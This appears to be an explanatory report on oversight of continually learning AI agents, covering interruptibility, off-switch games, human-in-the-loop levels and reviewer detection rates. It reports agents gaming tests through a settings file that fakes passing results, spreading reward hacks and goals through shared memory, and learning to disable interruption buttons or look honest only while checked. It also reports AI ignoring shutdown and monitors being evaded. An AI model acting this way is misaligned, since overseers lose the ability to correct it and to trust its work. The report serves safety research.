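Models differ greatly in how readily they copy cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but an earlier Claude model was among the most susceptible in a study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They showed agents code from a model that had learned to cheat on other tasks, including a settings file that made failed tests appear to pass. After ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and OpenAI's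 GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Cheating also spread through shared memory. A company can't assume that a model is resistant because another model from the same developer was.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, came closer to testing whether goals can spread. They put one agent with an unusual cause, such as saving whales or AI supremacy, in a team of six assigned to write software. The agent sent messages to try to convert the others, and the researchers checked whether the others wrote the cause into their own memory files. In one run with the whale cause, the agents started a whale preservation project and recorded it in their memory files.

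Harmful causes spread less than harmless ones. Three of the six models in one comparison never adopted AI supremacy, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. The researchers had also repeatedly refined the first agent's instructions to make the cause spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, which seems right for causes planted on purpose. It's less clear how well a warning would protect against a bad habit that looks like normal work.

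### Testing the path as well as the starting point

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing a system's trajectory, the path its behaviour takes as it learns. Evaluators would run many copies through long periods of simulated use. Some copies would receive scripted inputs or attacks, others would interact with simulated users who react to what they do, and others would choose their own next steps. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning, run safety and capability tests, and record how the results had changed. Without the pause, the system might learn to pass the tests.

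These runs could show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it. They would also provide data for training a monitor to forecast how a deployed system's behaviour will change. For example, the monitor might warn that an assistant's refusal rate will probably drop below an acceptable level after another month of similar conversations.

Forecasting could fail if small differences grow quickly. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, the gap between two nearly identical starting points grows roughly as

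gap after t sessions = initial gap × e^(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth. If the gap doubles every ten sessions, it is about 1,000 times larger after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only 33 sessions.

Simulated use could also miss some kinds of behaviour entirely. A learning system may have several states that it tends to settle into, which mathematicians call attractors. If every test run starts near a harmless attractor, they may all end there, while an unusual series of conversations leads a deployed copy to a harmful one. Simulation can therefore prove that a harmful state is reachable, but not that none exists, however many runs go well. The system might also recognise the simulation and behave better in it.

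Pacchiardi and colleagues take both problems from the mathematics of changing systems, and it is not yet clear how serious they are for AI agents. Developers may be able to avoid them by choosing update methods that make small differences shrink, or by pausing or reversing learning when forecasts become unreliable. In the meantime, even a crude trajectory test would be useful. Zhao and colleagues used only ordinary tasks and a safety test every 10 or 20 steps, and found a decline that a test at release would have missed.

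The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests looking inside the model as well. If researchers knew which internal mechanisms produce refusals, they could check after every update whether those mechanisms were still there, and perhaps catch a change before it affected behaviour. This would require new tools, because existing methods are mostly designed for fixed models.

### Readable memories and faster repairs

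Learning during use can also make a system safer. An agent's readable notes give monitors a record of what it has learned, which they wouldn't have for a frozen model without a memory. According to the LessWrong essay, an agent with a detailed memory of its past actions could also explain them better, if it was honest.

Developers could also correct faults sooner, by training an agent on a new situation within hours of it mishandling that situation. This might work better than adding another line to its instructions. They could include some general training in good conduct with every update, to counteract whatever the agent picks up from its work. *SafeCoEvo* shows that fast correction can work when the feedback identifies unsafe outcomes, although most of its gains came from written rules rather than training. According to the essay, methods that work well for teaching new skills may not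 work as well for teaching values.

These benefits depend heavily on how the system stores what it learns. According to the essay, changes are much more dangerous when people can't read them and when nothing limits how far they can move the system from the version that passed its tests. People can read what a system stores as text, but an agent can copy a file of bad habits to another agent much more easily than it can copy its weights.

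Fast learning can also weaken the checks on an agent. If the agent sees how a monitor scores its actions and learns from those scores, it is in effect training to get past the monitor. Developers who want quick corrections therefore need to keep some checks out of the agent's training and memory.

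## What a system learns from being corrected or stopped

The simplest check on an agent is a person who can stop it. If the agent keeps learning, each stop may also become training data. Suppose a coding agent starts deleting old log files, the user stops it, and training gives a reward of −1. The agent could learn to avoid that penalty by keeping the files, by turning down clean-up jobs, or by deleting files too fast for the user to react. The user wanted it to learn only the first of these, but the reward is consistent with all three.

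A developer can test which lesson the agent learned by giving it the same job in a copy of the system where nobody can stop it. If it deletes the files there, it hasn't learned that deleting them was wrong. If it turns down even harmless clean-up jobs, it has learned to avoid the situation. The check is easier when the agent keeps notes, because the developer can read whether it wrote "ask before deleting logs" or "delete everything in one command".

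### Interruptions that leave no trace

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, so it should go outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, which gives it a reward of 0. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though there was nothing wrong with carrying boxes.

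Whether it learns this depends on how it estimates the value of its actions. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next)

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s*′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually came next.

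Suppose stepping outside earns nothing, and the robot can then carry a box for a reward of 1 or go back in for 0. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a forced action, so pressing the button makes the robot go back in as if it had chosen to. If we ignore the discount, Q-learning's target for stepping outside is always 1 once the robot has learned what each action earns, because carrying a box is still the best action available. Sarsa's target is 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, which averages 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

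Safe-Sarsa fixes this with a small change. When a person interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one, which returns the target to about 1.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the limit, it acts as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa have this property and that Sarsa doesn't. The proofs assume bounded rewards, learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate, and a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The learner must also try every action in every situation infinitely often.

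This last assumption is a problem for an emergency stop, because the robot might never explore enough if the button always worked. The button therefore has to fail sometimes. Under one proposed schedule, it works with probability 1 − c/log t after *t* steps, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but slows down exploration. The result also puts no bound on how biased the robot may be before it reaches the limit.

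A safely interruptible learner learns nothing from being stopped, not even that the action was wrong. Orseau and Armstrong intend this because they assume the reward is already correct. The user with the log files would have to tell the system separately that deleting them was a mistake.

### Learning to get round the supervisor

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested whether two learning programs would learn to avoid being stopped. A simulated robot had to cross a small grid through a corridor where it had a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the run. It could disable the interruption by taking a longer path over a button. A program called A2C learned to use the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button, but only after the researchers changed the program to learn from the action the robot carried out rather than the one it had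 proposed.

A2C uses a policy gradient, and so does Cursor when it trains Tab. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible, so their proofs don't show that Tab or systems like it are.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that agents can learn different lessons from the same supervisor. Their agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, and could do either honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in the real task, while cheating earned 1 and 3. If the agent chose the real task, the supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor forced it to abort the real task, with a penalty of 3 points.

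| Method | Task it chose | In the simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor stops it |
| Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Would try to cheat |
| Evolution strategies (vary the whole policy and keep what earns most) | Real | Works honestly | Cheats |

Each method gave the same result in all 100 runs. Sarsa learned to avoid the supervised situation, and evolution strategies learned to avoid the interruption by looking honest during the check. No method learned that cheating was wrong, because the reward still favoured it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure is preferable, despite its low reward, because the supervisor can see it. Composer, a commercial system, also learned to avoid situations that might bring bad feedback, in its case by asking needless questions.

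Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. In another of their tests, the robot could drink whisky, which made its later moves partly random. Robots trained with methods that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because those methods ignored anything that changed the robot's actions. The robots that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted runs from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. Cursor ran into this kind of bias when it discarded examples with broken tool calls. If a failed run earns −1 and a stopped run is left out of training, an agent that is likely to fail does better by provoking someone to stop it.

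### The off-switch game

Someone who stops an agent usually has a reason, and a system that ignores the stop loses that information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the stop as evidence about what the person wants. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise *U*, the action's value to the person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

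If the person allows every good action and blocks every bad one, waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)]

The value of waiting is the average value of the action with every negative outcome replaced by zero. It can't be lower than the value of acting, E[U], or of switching off, which is 0. If the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad, waiting is strictly better than either acting or switching off.

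Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, while deferring to a perfect judge is worth 7. If the judge makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 when *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. The robot should defer even to a judge only slightly better than a coin toss, because its own decision is so close.

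Some people have too little judgment to be given an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. Their calculations assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

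### How learning weakens the reason to defer

The more confident the robot is, the less it gains from waiting. If it gives the action a probability *p* of being good, with the same values of +10 and −20, deferring is better when

e < 20(1 − p) / (20(1 − p) + 10p)

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Judge's error rate must be below |
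|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A person who is wrong 10% of the time is worth consulting when a robot is 90% confident that an action is good, but not when it is 99% confident. This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified, because among 100 actions at 99% confidence, that person would block about ten good ones and probably catch the one bad one.

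But the robot makes the same calculation when its confidence is mistaken. If its confidence has reached 99% but the true figure is still 70%, it acts at once and gets 1 on average, whereas deferring to the same person would have earned 5.7. A system that treats thumbs-up clicks as evidence of what people want could likewise become overconfident that they want flattery. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, but also that an agent made as uncertain as possible would be of little use.

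In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that learned what a person wanted from the person's orders. When the person sometimes gave poor orders, these robots eventually did better than one that always obeyed. They also obeyed less as they learned, until they followed only the orders that were best for the person.

### Robots that rule out the truth

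The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objects that uncertainty can't keep a powerful AI under control, because once the AI has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

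One reply is that an AI that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to defer. The objection then applies only to systems whose possible hypotheses about what people want don't include the truth, but such systems are easy to build. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features erred towards obedience.

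Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot should obey its first few orders without question while checking how well its model fits them. If the fit is poor, it should keep obeying. This worked well in their simulations with ten trial orders. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the check can also fail. If the robot's model can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, the robot will seem to predict the person's orders perfectly and then carry out the bad action.

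Carey also worked through a case where an AI has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function. In half of the cases with the error, the AI ignores an instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50 points. The average loss from this is 2.5 points, while the most anyone can gain from the game is 2. Forcing the AI to obey the shutdown instruction makes the expected result +0.9, but the expected loss returns if the AI can take a route that avoids the off switch.

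Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that people can verify separately, and an AI that has no incentive to remove or avoid it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that stop mechanisms operate outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them, and that people be able to redirect an agent mid-task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six current models on web tasks and found that they often kept relying on outdated assumptions after the user changed the request.

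### When the person knows less than the agent

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant, but an agent has often seen files that its user hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the agent knows something the person doesn't, the best joint plan may have the agent act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

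In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system, either the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code works on, and the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

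If the assistant always asks, without saying which code it has, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user could choose correctly every time, and the average would be 2. Full communication makes deferring safe here, but Garber and colleagues also found cases where adding a limited communication channel made the agent defer less.

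A person who knows too little may also approve something dangerous. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a broken shelf bracket that its operator can't see. Taking an item is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the expected value of taking the item is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and the operator would approve if asked. Since asking carries a penalty and wouldn't change the decision, the robot goes ahead and probably brings down the stack. If both understood a request for approval as a warning, the operator would stop the robot.

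Learning could make this worse. If the robot treated each uninformed approval as evidence that the operator wanted such actions, it would become more confident without good reason, and so less likely to ask.

### Training an agent to accept correction

Developers can also try to build acceptance of correction into the agent's goal. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, has the agent judge each action by the reward it would expect if it could prevent changes to its goal at no cost, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them. This produced the intended behaviour in simple grid worlds and, through instructions in the prompt, in language models. Both settings are much easier than one in which a model's weights change every few hours.

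A simpler approach is to reward deference during training. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and it asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents with almost any fixed goal have a reason to resist human override. It treats training for deference as the best reply to this argument, because deference might become stable once the agent has learned it, but it describes designing an agent that stays indifferent to whether it is corrected as an unsolved problem. Further training on users' reactions could also weaken deference, particularly if users give more positive feedback to agents that don't stop to ask.

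## Degrees of human oversight

An agent that accepts correction still needs someone who can correct it. People usually describe the degree of human oversight with three phrases. A person is in the loop if they approve each action before it takes effect, and on the loop if they watch and can intervene. If nobody does either, people are out of the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) drew the same distinctions between robotic weapons that fire only on a human command, those that fire under an operator who can override them, and those that fire with no human involvement.

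The phrases are reasonable shorthand, but a person's position depends on which task we count as the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if the loop is only managing speed and distance. Similarly, someone who approves an agent's plan to tidy a server, and then lets it run forty commands, is in the loop for the plan and out of it for the commands. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a plan gives that person no chance to catch an error in the details of one command.

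Writers also use the phrases differently. According to Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a human is "in the loop" under the EU guidelines if they can intervene in every decision cycle. Many people would call that "on the loop", since no decision has to wait for approval. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the American military to drop the phrases, partly because they set no minimum standard for what the person contributes.

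### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles that people control remotely under the sea. Their scale of automation has ten levels, which would look like this for an agent that frees disk space:

| Level | What happens | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person finds and deletes files without help | Does everything |
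| 2 | The agent lists every file that could go | In the loop |
| 3 | The agent narrows the list to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | The agent recommends one | In the loop |
| 5 | The agent deletes it if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | The agent deletes it unless the person objects within a set time | On the loop |
| 7 | The agent deletes it, then tells the person | On the loop only if the person can undo it |
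| 8 | The agent deletes it and tells the person if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | The agent deletes it and chooses whether to tell the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | The agent deletes it and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks, because the system now treats a lack of response as consent. If the system proposes deleting a file while the person is at lunch, the file is kept at level 5 but deleted at level 6.

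In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the levels were a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and were never meant as a guide to design. They also give a whole system one number, which hides differences between its parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and designers can automate each of these to a different degree.

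*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks suspicious regions on a brain scan and estimates the probability of a bleed. The analysis is highly automated, but a doctor decides on treatment. The doctor's control can be weaker than it looks, because a doctor who looks only at the marked regions will miss any bleed the tool missed. The same problem can arise with the disk-cleaning agent at level 5. If it reports "14 old logs, unused since March" and the person approves, that person has judged the agent's summary and not the files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that having a human in the loop is a real solution only if that person can independently see what is happening in it.

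Automating the last function has a different drawback. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people did better in a simulated control task when the computer carried out the actions, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, they recovered less well than people who had been carrying out the actions themselves.

### Five roles for the user

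*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by what they leave for the user to do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to act without user involvement, and illustrates this with an agent that researches and writes a report.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked, and may suggest searches | Plans and directs all the work |
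| Collaborator | Does its share of a joint plan | Edits the agent's work or takes over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comments, pauses it or requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step | Approves or rejects that step |
| Observer | Does everything | Reads the logs and can switch it off |

The agent asks a consultant what the report should look like. It asks an approver only to confirm a format it has already picked.

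Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. The agent in their example has the same model and tools in all five roles. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user constantly, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency even if it runs unattended. A company can therefore make an agent safer by limiting what it can access, as well as by making it consult its user more often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox that limits access by isolating the agent's tools.

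The argument that developers can separate autonomy from capability is convincing, but the test that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose for measuring autonomy doesn't keep the two separate. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds approvals, then advice, until the agent reaches a target score. The less help the agent needs, the higher its autonomy level. A more capable agent will tend to need less help, so it could rank as more autonomous even if its developer designed it to consult people.

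### Do more capable agents get more freedom?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, stopped to ask something or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cut-off for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that capability wasn't the only cause and that the models could have handled more autonomy than people gave them. The evidence is suggestive, but users moving gradually to each new model could also have smoothed out the jumps.

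Users' experience seems to matter too. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them had apparently moved from being in the loop to being on it. (Some may have preferred this from the start, since people who like leaving an agent alone are probably more likely to reach 750 sessions.)

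Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would expect this if people gave an agent more freedom when it got better results, although the staff were also getting more practice.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would no longer ask the user to approve actions by default and would have an automated classifier check them instead. This is the best evidence that autonomy is a design choice, since changing a default setting can give many agents more freedom in one day without changing their abilities. But Anthropic also gave a reason that depends on ability: auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. Greater capability therefore makes the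 approval step less practical to keep, though it doesn't remove the step by itself.

### Adding review of updates

These scales describe a system at one moment. A system that learns also needs a scale for how closely people check its updates. They may approve each update, test updates in batches before release, audit them afterwards, or not check them at all.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang partly allow for this with a proposed "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate covers a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and working environment, and a change to any of them can invalidate it. Renewal could be quicker after a minor change, but Cursor's agent Composer, on its five-hour training cycle, would still need nearly five renewals a day. An agent could also invalidate its own certificate by writing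 a note, if its notes count as part of its prompts.

Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for problems across many outputs and may lead to retraining. Systemic oversight can reveal drift, but the retraining that follows is another update that someone has to check.

The table below combines the two scales. Where it mentions notes, it is about changes to an agent's memory and not to its weights.

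| | Each update approved | Batches tested before release | Audits afterwards | No review of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Claude Code with approval prompts and notes that the user approves | GitHub's edit suggestions | Claude Code with approval prompts and notes that the user sometimes reads | Claude Code with approval prompts and unread notes |
| On the loop | Claude Code with prompts off, a user watching and approved notes | Composer with a programmer watching | Claude Code with prompts off, a user watching and notes sometimes read | Claude Code with prompts off, a user watching and unread notes |
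| Out of the loop | Claude Code alone overnight with approved notes | BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot | Zhao and colleagues' experimental agents, which got a safety test every 10 or 20 steps | Claude Code alone overnight with unread notes |

Claude Code appears in most of the cells because its position in the table depends on a few settings and its user's habits. It also belongs in two columns because Anthropic tests new weights before release, regardless of what happens to the notes. A single label such as "human in the loop" would cover the whole top row, including a user who approves every command but has never opened the file that shapes those commands.

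The work required to move left in the table depends on how many users share each update. If five engineers spent an hour on each new version of Composer, their review would take about 25 hours a day and cover every user. But if a million people each had an agent that wrote one note a day, and checking a note took ten seconds, the checking would take about 2,800 hours a day. No company is likely to pay for that. Users could check their own agents' notes instead, and they are the people most likely to know whether a note is true.

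### Four hard cases

Someone who approves every action without reading it counts as a human in the loop but stops no mistakes. Such people are hard to identify from their approvals. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command, but most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which gives Anthropic a reason to suspect inattention when they approve commands.

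Even people who read an agent's work may miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The study therefore distinguishes between how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do, and whether their oversight works.

A person who watches an agent send emails and has half a second to stop each one is nominally on the loop. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, which leaves at most 0.3 seconds to read the message and decide. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon with supervision this limited as effectively out of the loop, and the same should apply to this agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might not work for agents in general, particularly when their actions are irreversible.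 For emails, a simple remedy is to hold each one for a minute before it goes out.

One person watching a hundred agents may have enough time for each decision but not for all of them. Suppose each agent asks for help once an hour, at random, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. The person is then busy for 50 minutes of every hour. If *s* is the handling time and ρ is the share of time the person is busy, queueing theory gives

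average wait = sρ / (2(1 − ρ))

With *s* = 30 seconds and ρ = 0.83, an agent waits about 75 seconds on average before the person looks at its request. With 119 agents the wait is about half an hour, and with more than 120 the queue grows without limit. The formula also assumes that the agents run into trouble independently. If they share a model and a bad update makes all hundred ask at once, the last one waits nearly 50 minutes, so reviewing updates helps prevent a backlog of actions to review.

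An AI reviewer that a person has appointed, such as the classifier in auto mode, is the most common of these cases and the hardest to classify. If the user has gone home, no person approves or watches the agent's actions, so people are out of the loop. They still have some control, though, because Anthropic's classifier returns decisions to the user after it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. People also chose the classifier's rules, and DiNapoli complains that talk of loops leaves out this kind of earlier involvement.

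The case for appointing an AI reviewer is only as strong as the evidence behind it, and the reviewer can change, so its updates need review too. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic improved it. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

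### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information about what the agent is doing, time to consider it, the skill to recognise a mistake, the authority to object and a working way to intervene. The person with half a second lacks time, and the people in *Looks Fine to Me* lacked either the right information or the skill to know it was missing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar list and concludes that approval is largely a formality without these conditions.

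Because a reviewer needs all five, small weaknesses add up. Suppose each requirement is met in 90% of the cases where the ones before it are met. The share of wrong actions that the reviewer can stop is then at most

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%

Perfecting one of them raises this only to 66%. If any of them is missing entirely, the reviewer stops nothing, however good the rest are. A disconnected stop button, for example, is what Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call a pseudo-option in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*.

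A person who approves without reading may have all five and not use them. Sterz and colleagues cover this case with two further conditions, that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk and has enough self-control to act on that wish. They don't treat inattention as simply a personal failing, since watching a fleet of self-driving cars could be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

Overseers can have authority on paper without any real power to intervene. In an experiment with a simulated drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw less of a connection between themselves and a crash. These perceptions were probably accurate. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad arrangements create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

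People who review updates need the same five things. Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, its tests gave reviewers no information about flattery, and the expert testers who had doubts didn't have the final say.

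## How well human review catches mistakes

A reviewer can have all the information, time, skill and authority that oversight requires, along with a stop button, and still miss a mistake. The detection rate is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops. Researchers can't measure this rate in ordinary use, because unnoticed mistakes go uncounted, so they plant mistakes and record which reviewers stop them.

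### One planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for its August 2026 comparison of human reviewers and auto mode. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

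Anthropic also says how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of its 116 misses, but they refused six. Commands that were hard for the classifier to catch seem to have been hard for people to catch too, which makes a person a weaker backup than one would expect from the overall detection rate.

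How the person and the classifier share the decision matters even more. If a command is stopped when either one objects, the pair catches 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. If the person can overrule the classifier, so that a command is stopped only when both object, the pair catches 137, or 13%. People would probably look harder at a command the classifier had just flagged, so the true figure should be higher.

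The testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and a developer who could lose a real database might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. A bigger problem is that Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms there were in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't make them safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

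Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each one for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. For example, if the monitoring flagged 48 manual sessions and 125 auto mode sessions, and each mode had three seriously harmful sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% with no difference in safety.

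### Tired reviewers and trusting ones

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Because each tester saw only one such command, these figures compare different people. Those who click fastest get through the most prompts, so some of the decline may come from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

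Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers who saw the command early still approved it 83% of the time. One likely reason is that dangerous commands are rare. People who rarely find anything decide sooner that nothing is there. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for a tool in cluttered images, much like X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

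Another problem is automation bias, which means relying on a computer's judgment in place of one's own, either by following bad advice or by failing to notice a problem the computer didn't report. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* with students who monitored a simulated cockpit. When a usually correct computer aid failed to report certain events, students using it responded correctly to 59% of them, although their instruments showed everything they needed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

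Expertise helps reviewers catch mistakes, but even experienced reviewers miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% and 46% correctly.

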